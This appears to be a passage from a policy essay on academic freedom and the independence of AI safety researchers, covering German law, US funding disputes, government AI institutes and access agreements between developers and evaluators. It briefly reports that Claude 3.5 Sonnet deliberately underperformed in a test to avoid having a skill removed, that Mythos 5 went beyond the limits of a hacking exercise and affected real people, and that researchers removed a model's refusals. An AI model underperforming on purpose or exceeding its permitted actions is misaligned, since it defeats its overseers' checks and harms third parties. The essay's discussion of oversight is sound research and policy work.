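The university had done outstanding work before then. Its first floor displays photographs of Nobel laureates who once belonged to it, including Albert Einstein, Max Planck, Robert Koch and the historian Theodor Mommsen. Östling counts more than twenty others and notes that almost all worked there in the early decades of the twentieth century. Many of their careers therefore overlapped with Althoff's rule or the Arons case.

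This is good evidence that scholars can do excellent work under a state that can punish them. Althoff's Prussia paid generously and usually wanted the work its scientists did. Koch's research on bacteria helped the state fight epidemics, and the theory of relativity posed no threat to the government.

The photographs of laureates are weaker evidence that researchers need no protection, because they leave out everyone denied a post for his religion or politics, and the work that others avoided to be safe. The state clashed with scholars mostly over theology, philosophy and politics, where their conclusions could affect its authority. The photographs also show how quickly a government can squander such an achievement, since few of the laureates are from after 1933.

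### Restraint becomes law

West Germany's constitution, the Basic Law of 1949, guarantees in Article 5(3) that "arts and sciences, research and teaching shall be free." The article binds every state authority directly, and scholars can enforce it in court. Krüper and Hatun (2026), in *Wissenschaftsfreiheit*, describe it as primarily an individual's right of defence against the state. The article still allows some interventions, such as a university stopping a dangerous experiment to protect people's lives.

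The Federal Constitutional Court explained what the article requires in a judgment of 29 May 1973. Lower Saxony had reorganised its universities so that students, assistants and other staff shared decisions with the professors, and several hundred academics had complained. The court accepted this in principle but required that professors have at least half the votes on teaching and a majority on research and appointments, so that people without relevant expertise could not outvote them.

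The judges also found two obligations in Article 5(3). The state must not interfere in a scholar's research and teaching, and it must provide the staff, money and organisation that make free scholarship possible. They reasoned that in much of modern science, scholars cannot use this freedom without expensive institutions, which in practice only the state maintains. Humboldt had similarly argued that the state should supply the external means of scholarship and not interfere in it.

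According to Calliess, in *The Scope and Limits of Academic Freedom*, the court has repeatedly stated that science serves state and society best when it is free from ideas of social utility and political expediency. This is a version of the claim Humboldt asked officials to believe, and a German judge can now hold a minister to it.

Universities as well as individuals can invoke the article. In Humboldt-Universität zu Berlin's *University Autonomy*, the constitutional lawyer Christoph Möllers writes that governments have tested this right mostly by putting outsiders, such as business representatives, on university committees. The court has often had to remind legislators that universities are neither companies nor administrative offices. Hillgruber (2019) explains that the court's more recent rulings let parliament depart from traditional self-government but still require that researchers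 take part in decisions that affect their work.

### The gaps in German protection

Article 5(3) does not guarantee a university steady funding, and Möllers doubts that it would always prevent a closure. This is consistent with the 1973 judgment, under which the state must maintain a system where free research is possible, but no particular institute can demand a certain sum next year. A government that wants to hurt a critic can therefore decline to renew a grant, and if it gives no reason, the critic has little basis for a legal challenge.

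A 2024 affair in the federal research ministry showed how such pressure might begin. That May, police cleared a pro-Palestinian protest camp at the Free University of Berlin, and lecturers at the city's universities signed an open letter defending the students' right to protest. The ministry's leadership then asked officials to examine whether the signatories had broken the law and whether the ministry could withdraw their funding. Journalists revealed the request in June. The minister, Bettina Stark-Watzinger, blamed her state secretary, Sabine Döring, and removed her from office. The ministry said Döring had worded her request misleadingly.

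Döring was a professor of philosophy, about as close as a modern ministry can come to Humboldt's official who understands scholarship from the inside. No signatory lost a grant, but anyone who signs the next letter knows that somebody in a ministry once thought of taking grants away. According to Blätter, a German political monthly, people are still alarmed by the affair. Germany has narrowly dropped out of the top tenth of the Academic Freedom Index, an international ranking based on expert assessments, and Börzel, in *Academic Freedom under Pressure*, lists the affair among the events that influenced the country's standing. She also stresses that political attempts to interfere met strong public resistance.

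The Volkswagen Foundation, a private research funder, commissioned a study of further weaknesses from Möllers, who published it with two colleagues in August 2026. According to Rehländer's summary in *Protecting Academic Freedom*, the three consider Article 91b of the Basic Law the "Achilles' heel" of German research law. The article lets the federal government and the sixteen states fund research together, but agreements on universities need every state's consent. One hostile state government could therefore block money for universities across Germany or demand something in return for its vote.

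In July 2026 the body through which the governments coordinate this funding dropped the unanimity requirement from its own rules. The veto over university agreements remains, because only a constitutional amendment can remove it. Möllers and his colleagues propose letting a state opt out of paying its share without stopping the others. They also advise universities to set clear voting rules and record how they reach decisions, so that a court can check later. German academics often settle matters informally, which works well until somebody wants to obstruct a decision.

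The study warns universities not to accept informal assurances from politicians, since the next government does not have to honour them. Even so, it concedes that science will always depend partly on ministries that "exercise restraint even where their powers allow for intervention". German researchers still need such restraint, but two centuries of law have made them much less dependent on it than de Wette was.

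### Harvard and the American courts

The US Constitution has no article on academic freedom, though the First Amendment protects speech. In 2025 the Trump administration began to withhold research money from universities to make them change their policies. Harvard rejected the administration's demands that April, and the government froze and then terminated grants to the university's researchers. It justified this by saying that Harvard had been slow to deal with antisemitism.

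Harvard sued, and in September 2025 the federal judge Allison Burroughs ruled that the government had illegally retaliated against the university. She restored more than $2.6 billion in funding. *Appeals court weighs judge's authority to restore Trump administration funding cuts* (Casey and Thanawala, 2026) reports that she also found the research had little connection to discrimination against Jews. A medical researcher whose grant the government had cancelled could do nothing about how the university handled campus protests.

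The government appealed, and the First Circuit, the federal appeals court in Boston, heard the case on 5 October 2026. The government's lawyer told the judges that "there's no First Amendment right to money", as The Harvard Crimson's *Trump Administration Asks First Circuit to Reinstate Harvard Funding Cuts* (2026) reports. He argued that Harvard's rights came from its contracts, so the dispute belonged in the Court of Federal Claims, which can order the government to pay damages for a broken contract but does not decide whether the government has punished somebody for their opinions.

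The Supreme Court had accepted a similar argument in August 2025, in a dispute over terminated health research grants. But the judges in Boston seemed sceptical of this one, according to Law360's *1st Circ. Doubts Harvard Grant Fight Belongs In Claims Court*.

The lawyer was right that nobody has a right to a grant, but a government that is free to refuse a benefit can still be barred from withdrawing it to punish speech. A researcher with this protection can lose her grant because the money has run out, but not because the president dislikes her university.

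Other universities chose differently. Columbia, which lost about $400 million in grants in March 2025, agreed in July to pay more than $220 million to settle with the government and get most of them back. The government suspended $584 million in grants to the University of California, Los Angeles, that summer. Researchers in the University of California system had already filed their own lawsuit, and by the end of September a judge had ordered the government to restore most of the money.

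Legal protection worked for Harvard, but the university was still defending its victory a year and a half after the first freeze. It could afford to because it has the largest endowment of any university, and even a rich university like Columbia preferred to pay. A small institute might have closed before the first hearing. Legal protection was also slow for Hungary's Central European University. Humboldt-Universität zu Berlin's *University Autonomy for the Common Good* notes that the Court of Justice of the European Union upheld academic freedom against the Orbán government, but by the time of the ruling in 2020 the university had moved most of its teaching to Vienna.

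An institute that studies AI safety would therefore need quick interim protection as well as a right to sue. A law could require the government to keep paying a terminated grant until a court rules, unless there is evidence of fraud. That would occasionally waste money on bad projects, but it would remove most of the advantage a government gains from delay.

### The state's own interest in AI

AI safety research can easily embarrass a modern government, as physics rarely did the Kaiser's ministers, because governments promote AI for investment and growth and also buy it. In July 2025 the US defence department awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. In February of that year the British government signed an agreement with Anthropic to explore using its models in public services, on the same day that it renamed its AI institute.

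A government's attitude to a research finding may depend on whether it has already committed itself. If a tax office has used a model for two years to decide whose returns to examine, and researchers then find that the model works less carefully when it has no reason to expect a check, the finding would be useful to the public and to the tax office. The minister who approved the contract would have wanted to know this before the purchase, but would now have to explain it to parliament, and thousands of taxpayers might appeal.

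Defence ministries have a further reason for discomfort, because the army's enemies can also read about a published weakness in a model the army uses. This can justify delaying publication of the details, but a ministry can also use it as an excuse to hide a bad purchase, and outsiders usually can't tell which it is doing.

Governments also want accurate warnings. No prime minister benefits from a disaster that his experts could have predicted, and Burnham read the AI Security Institute's letter to MPs although it was alarming. A state has many departments with different interests, so a security agency may welcome a finding that the business ministry resents. This makes suppression less likely than it would be inside a company with a single product. But researchers with non-domination would be protected from interference regardless of which department had the most influence.

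### Which protections government AI institutes have

Four protections would do most to bind a government that disliked a finding:

- A statute would fix the institute's purpose and forbid ministers to direct its findings. Ministers could then change its mission only through parliament.
- Fixed terms would let its head serve for a set number of years, with dismissal only for misconduct or incapacity. Senior researchers would need permanent or long contracts.
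- A right to publish would allow the institute to release its results without a minister's approval, apart from narrowly defined secrets.
- Access to the courts would let the institute and its researchers challenge a dismissal, a cancelled budget or a ban on publication.

These safeguards depend on one another. A director with a five-year term can do little if every report needs approval, and a right to publish protects a researcher less if their contract is about to end. Möllers and his colleagues consider secure employment one of the most important practical conditions of academic freedom. In their view, the small share of German researchers with permanent posts weakens a right that appears strong in law.

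Existing government AI institutes have few of these protections:

| Protection | UK AI Security Institute | US centre (CAISSI) | Germany's planned institute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statute | None of its own; the prime minister could move it to another department | Founded by the executive, which has since changed its mission | Not settled |
| Fixed terms | No statutory term for its director | None that prevented a director's removal within days | Not settled |
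| Right to publish | Publishes much, but its staff need official authority | Officials stopped it from publishing assessments in June 2026 | Recommended by outside experts, not settled |
| Access to courts | Cannot sue the government it belongs to; staff have ordinary employment rights | Cannot sue on its own behalf; staff have civil service remedies | Depends on its legal form |

The British institute has had considerable freedom in practice, and it publishes serious research. In Pettit's terms, it has had non-interference without non-domination, because the government has left it alone but could still interfere at will. The American centre had the same weak protection, but its government interfered more. Its staff also have less protection for their speech than a Harvard professor, because the Supreme Court ruled in 2006 that the First Amendment does not cover what public employees say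 as part of their official duties.

Britain already has a public body with stronger protection. The Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR) publishes the official forecasts for the economy and public finances, which often embarrass the chancellor, the finance minister. A 2011 law gives it complete discretion over how it works. Its leading members serve five-year terms, and the chancellor needs the consent of a parliamentary committee to appoint or dismiss them.

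In September 2022 Liz Truss's government got around this law by announcing large tax cuts without asking the OBR for a forecast, although the OBR had offered to prepare one. It did this without altering any figures or dismissing anyone. Investors were alarmed, partly because the forecast was missing, and in 2024 Parliament closed the gap by allowing the OBR to assess major measures on its own initiative. An AI institute would need the same power. Otherwise a minister who could not change its findings could avoid asking it to test a model the government had just bought.

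A government might reasonably refuse to give all four protections to a body that handles secret knowledge about weapons, and could fund its most independent critics elsewhere. In Germany, a professor who studies the safety of the models that ministries use can invoke Article 5(3), but lawyers dispute how far the article covers researchers in a ministry's own institute, who work under instructions. A university chair in AI safety would therefore have constitutional protection from the start, while the new institute would have only the independence its founders agreed to in writing.

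## Access to the developers' models

The constitution may protect a professor of AI safety from interference by ministers, but she still can't study a model if its owner refuses her access. Berlin's scholars rarely had this problem. The city's libraries, collections and observatory belonged to the state, and Humboldt wanted the university and the academy to share them. In 1846 the astronomer Johann Galle needed his director's permission to search for Neptune with the state's telescope in Berlin, but the planet had no owner who could refuse to let him study it.

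The most capable AI models belong to the companies that researchers want to examine, so a state can pay for salaries and computers and still be unable to supply the models its researchers are meant to study. A developer can put pressure on a researcher through five channels, and public money does least to reduce the pressure that comes through model access and permission to publish.

### What a researcher can see

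Most outside researchers study a model as customers, sending it questions and recording the answers. Qi and colleagues removed GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals with only a customer account. Customers can measure how often a model gives dangerous advice and compare it with competing models. But they often can't tell whether a refusal comes from the model or from a separate filter, and the developer may change the model before anyone can repeat an experiment.

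Deeper technical access can include the model's unedited reasoning, a version without safeguards, or its weights, the numbers set in training that determine how the model behaves. AISI tested the hacking skills of Anthropic's Mythos 5 without the safeguards the company puts on models for general release. A tester who sees only refusals cannot know what a criminal could do after getting around the safeguards. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, argues that evaluators will need more access to find ways around safeguards as models become more sophisticated.

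In Apollo Research's arithmetic test, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored worse when a good score would have led to the removal of its arithmetic skill. Anyone who can query the model can observe this. A researcher with the weights could also look for the right answer in the model's internal calculations while it was giving a wrong one. Finding it there would be much better evidence that the model was deliberately giving wrong answers.

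Testing before release happens while the developer can still add a safeguard or postpone the launch, even if it goes no deeper than a test a customer could run.

Researchers working inside a company can study things that no test of a finished model reveals, such as how the company trains its models and how much its staff rely on unreleased ones. METR did this at Anthropic between August and October 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR devoted the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff to the work for eleven weeks. It held about fifteen interviews and examined internal figures on test scores, computing, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, though 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised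 it.

*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a discrepancy that only someone with inside access could have noticed. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version of the same report, the company gave a central estimate just below two and considered a higher figure plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one indicator in the private version and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

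### What researchers can do without permission

A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up most of its power over researchers who study the model. A researcher can download the model, retrain it, examine its internals and publish what she finds. The developer cannot retrieve her copy, and a critic can repeat her experiment on the same model ten years later.

Open-weight models lag behind the best closed ones and come without the filters and monitoring of a commercial product. Many developers publish the weights but not the training data, and Koth (2025), in *There is a Model for That*, argues that scientists cannot verify or reproduce results without the data and the training process. A study of an open-weight model can therefore show that a failure is possible, but not whether the newest closed model has it.

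Public bodies can also pay for a model of their own. Two French public research organisations, CNRS and GENCI, funded the training of BLOOM, a language model built by more than 1,000 researchers from over 70 countries. It came out in mid-2022 and, by Koth's account, matched OpenAI's GPT-3, then two years old, on standard tests. The BLOOM team disclosed its methods and data, so a researcher who finds a prejudice in the model can look for its source in the texts it was trained on. Funding a model comparable to today's leading ones would cost far more, because training costs multiply every year.

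Public computing centres are the closest modern equivalent of Berlin's observatory. Koth's examples include the British AI Research Resource, a similar American programme and the Swiss AI Initiative, which all offer academics computing power. A team could use such a centre to train a small model with a deliberate fault and see whether a safety test finds it. This is a good way to check the test because the team already knows the fault is there. But a public centre cannot run Mythos unless Anthropic provides the weights.

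Koth hopes that public infrastructure will free science from dependence on a few companies. Such infrastructure could do this for theory and for research into how failures arise, but anyone who wants to know whether a particular closed model is safe still needs its owner's cooperation.

### The White House and AISI

The British state funds AISI and houses it at the centre of government, but AISI has no legal power to make a company share a model. As Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, AISI relies on the developers' goodwill, and only legislation could change that.

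In 2026 access turned out to depend on the American government's goodwill too. By July the Trump administration was dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI, according to *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026). Early in September Anthropic left AISI out of the pre-release tests of Mythos 5.1. *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026) noted that this had not happened with an Anthropic model before. Anthropic said that only certain American organisations could use the model and that it was working with the US government to widen access.

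On 24 September Politico reported that the Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from AISI until American agencies had reviewed them. Stan (2026) writes in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* that a British official confirmed the report. A senior American official said that the government wanted to secure its own systems before partners received the models, and that this had been its policy with every new frontier model, "because they're American companies".

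Two days before the report, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) lists these as the models AISI would miss. AISI could still have bought access to any model on public sale, but too late to influence its release.

The administration then changed its mind. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) cites a Telegraph report of 11 October that developers could again give AISI early access. The Telegraph's report came 17 days after Politico's, but at least 32 days after Anthropic had left AISI out of the Mythos 5.1 tests.

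The Americans had a defensible reason for a short delay. A model that is good at finding security holes is most dangerous before anyone has repaired them, and a head start helps the people repairing them. But Britain had no legal means of contesting the request or limiting the length of the delay.

AISI kept its budget and staff throughout, but it lost access because a foreign government had more influence over the developers than Britain did. More British money would not have changed that. Nobody has reported that an AISI finding provoked the request, so the episode is not a case of retaliation.

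The American testing centre, by contrast, has had trouble with publishing rather than access. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reports that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed agreements with the government in May to let the centre test their models. When officials stopped the centre from publishing in June, Gizmodo expected it to keep evaluating models internally.

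### The terms that developers set

METR has worked under several sets of terms in 2026. In February and March it ran a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, which gave it their most capable internal models and non-public information about how they used and monitored AI. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, none of the companies could block the public report, but each could remove non-public information about itself. Each could also leave the pilot without public notice at any time before approving what METR could disclose.

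Anthropic had more power over a review of its August report on the risks of misalignment, in which models pursue aims their developers did not intend. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclose in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that the company could have redacted or vetoed anything they wrote. It did neither, and they made only small changes after its comments.

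In September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's. Anthropic announced on 15 October that METR had begun this work. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Anthropic gave six METR staff company equipment, workspace and access to internal tools. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) explains that Anthropic can require them to redact certain sensitive findings but cannot veto their reports.

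OpenAI followed in mid-November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

| Arrangement | Who can end access | Who can cut or delay reports |
|---|---|---|
| AISI's tests before release | The developer; in September 2026 the White House also asked developers to withhold models | The British government, whose authority AISI's staff need to publish |
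| METR's pilot with four developers | Each developer, at first without public notice | Each developer could redact its own information, but none could block the report |
| METR's review of Anthropic's misalignment report | Anthropic | Anthropic could redact or veto |
| METR's staff inside Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic can redact some information but not veto |
| OpenAI's four assessors | OpenAI, which no law obliges to continue | OpenAI can redact and can request a delay |

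Anthropic could have vetoed the review by Jurkovic and colleagues but cut nothing from it. It could not veto METR's November assessment, yet removed most of the best evidence from it. The likely reason is that evaluators with deeper access have more to report, which gives the developer more to cut. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's own risk report, while METR's team later saw far more confidential material.

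METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material. It used this right to publish a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. Readers can judge how much of a conclusion they have to take on trust, though they still can't check that part.

Evaluators can also show how a company's comments changed their reports. METR (2026) published both the original and updated versions of its review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, with an appendix on the differences. OpenAI's right to ask for a delay needs similar openness, because a warning about a model is most useful while people are deciding whether to use it. An assessor could print each report's completion date beside its publication date.

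### Does fear of losing access soften criticism?

If Schuckmann was right that whoever controls scholars' livelihoods can control the scholars, public money should protect a researcher even when a developer can refuse her access to its models. She would keep her salary and could switch to open-weight models. She could also make the refusal public, which would embarrass a company that boasts of outside testing.

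This works better for a professor than for an institute whose main task is to test the newest models. Wählisch warns that such an institute may lose a company's cooperation if it criticises the company too forcefully.

The best evidence that he is right comes from METR, because it depends on developers mainly for access rather than money. In its report on the spring pilot, METR admitted that its need for good relations with the companies had influenced the design of the process and its own smaller judgements. It let companies leave silently, contested relatively few redactions, and tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. It also sometimes left out an unflattering claim that it could not firmly defend and did not consider especially relevant.

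METR stands by its conclusions, and a careful evaluator would drop any claim it could not defend, whomever it concerned. Caution explains the other concessions less well. A ministry choosing between two developers would want the comparison that METR avoided. If a fifth company had joined the pilot and left when the results looked bad, the public might never have known.

METR has nevertheless contradicted a company it depends on. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the company's own early-warning threshold. METR published the review in November, weeks after Anthropic announced METR's access.

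AISI has also published findings that were awkward for a developer. In its 4 August report on the July testing incident, it disclosed that Mythos 5 had gone beyond the limits of a hacking exercise in nine of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations. AISI was partly to blame because it had left the model connected to the internet. Such an incident would have been hard to keep quiet, so the report is weaker evidence of courage than METR's disagreement with Anthropic.

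A month later, Anthropic left AISI out of the Mythos 5.1 tests. There is no evidence that the two events are connected, and the American restrictions are enough to explain the exclusion. The two organisations went on working on the incident, and Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) appeared on 23 October alongside a separate report on AISI's website. But when access is voluntary, a developer that wanted to punish a tester could give another reason, and outsiders would have trouble disproving it.

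Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, concludes without qualification that it is not, because METR has too few staff and close social ties to Anthropic, and because Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has. Gyges is right about revocation, and the new terms have not changed this. But the conclusion is too strong, since METR has since told the public something that Anthropic's own report did not.

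So far, dependence on access seems to have affected METR's choice of comparisons and its willingness to argue over redactions more than its main conclusions. But METR reached those conclusions when it judged the immediate danger to be limited. Nobody yet knows how an evaluator would behave if its report could stop a launch worth billions and the developer could send the evaluator's staff home the next day.

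### Access by law

European Union law can already force a developer to give regulators access to a model. Under Article 92 of the AI Act, the European Commission's AI Office may evaluate a general-purpose model if the developer's documents do not settle whether the developer complies with the Act. The Office may also do so to investigate a risk that could affect the whole Union, especially after a warning from its scientific panel. It can demand access through a programming interface or other technical means, including source code, and the Commission can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation.

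The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since August 2026. A developer that refuses access risks a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. If the Commission appointed experts from METR, which already assists the AI Office, they could examine a model without the developer's invitation, which they now need.

The Act does less for researchers with questions of their own. The Commission decides which model to examine and why, so its experts are testing for the state. The Act also generally exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, so the AI Office has a weak case for examining a model that a developer uses only internally. The Act's confidentiality rules protect trade secrets, and the Commission does not have to publish everything its experts find.

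Another European law goes further towards free research. Article 40 of the Digital Services Act concerns online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. It allows researchers to obtain the companies' internal data in order to study risks to society, such as the spread of illegal content:

1. A researcher applies to a national regulator. She must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose her funding, show that she can protect the data, and promise to publish her results free of charge.
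2. If she meets the conditions, the regulator in the country where the company is based orders it to provide the data.
3. The company has 15 days to object that it does not have the data, or that access would endanger security or trade secrets. It must then propose another way to meet the request.
4. The regulator decides.

The researcher chooses her own question, and the company cannot end her access because it dislikes her findings. The procedure for requesting internal data opened only in October 2025, so there is little experience with it. The law also entitles researchers to data that is already public on the platforms. In December 2025, two years after opening its case, the Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing access to such data. A developer might replace its leading model several times while such a case was pending.

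A similar law for AI could let a university researcher apply to study a model on the developer's machines. It should also require developers to keep retired models available for a few years, so that other researchers could repeat a disputed test. According to EconoTimes, Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face considers repeatable tests and the evaluators' expertise important alongside access. The regulator would decide who received access and could favour researchers whom the government liked, so the law would have to bind it to published criteria and allow applicants to appeal.

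A British or EU law would still have to be enforced against companies based in the United States. If the White House objected, a developer might keep a model out of the European market rather than defy its own government. Legal orders also cannot make a company's staff helpful. METR learned what many of Anthropic's figures meant by talking to the people who used them, and even then Anthropic could decline individual requests, as Brinsa notes. A state that can compel access would therefore still benefit from encouraging voluntary arrangements.

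### Security and trade secrets

Developers have serious reasons for limiting access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some of the relevant information could help malicious actors and that some, such as details of the company's computing and training, is commercially sensitive. A thief who copies a model's weights can use them indefinitely, and every extra person with access is another person a foreign intelligence service could bribe or deceive.

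This is a strong argument against sending copies of the weights to fifty universities. It is weaker against letting researchers work on the company's equipment, as METR's staff do at Anthropic. Evaluators can also limit what their own colleagues know. METR (2026) sorts information into six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename.

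Trade secrets are harder to handle, because the same document may both help a rival and embarrass its owner. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, conceded that the redactions made METR's assessment harder to check, but argued that the redacted details could show other developers how to go faster. Someone who cared only about safety might also want to withhold them from other developers. METR wrote that the redactions left readers relying on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

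Anthropic made these redactions itself, although it had an interest in the result. The Digital Services Act lets a regulator settle this kind of dispute, and an AI law could let a judge or a small panel with security clearance read the unredacted report. The reviewers could uphold a redaction that hid a training method and overrule one that only protected the company's reputation. Such a review would take time and expose the confidential material to a few more people.

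Amodei compared the evaluators inside Anthropic to the supervisors whom regulators place in banks. Those supervisors are more secure than METR's staff because a bank cannot send them away. But they keep most of what they learn confidential, and the public relies on their power to make the bank change its conduct. METR can publish its conclusions but cannot order Anthropic to do anything. A state that gives its AI researchers a right of entry could accept similar secrecy if some authority had to act on what they found. Otherwise, their findings can have an effect only if other people read them, so the developer should have much less say over what they publish.
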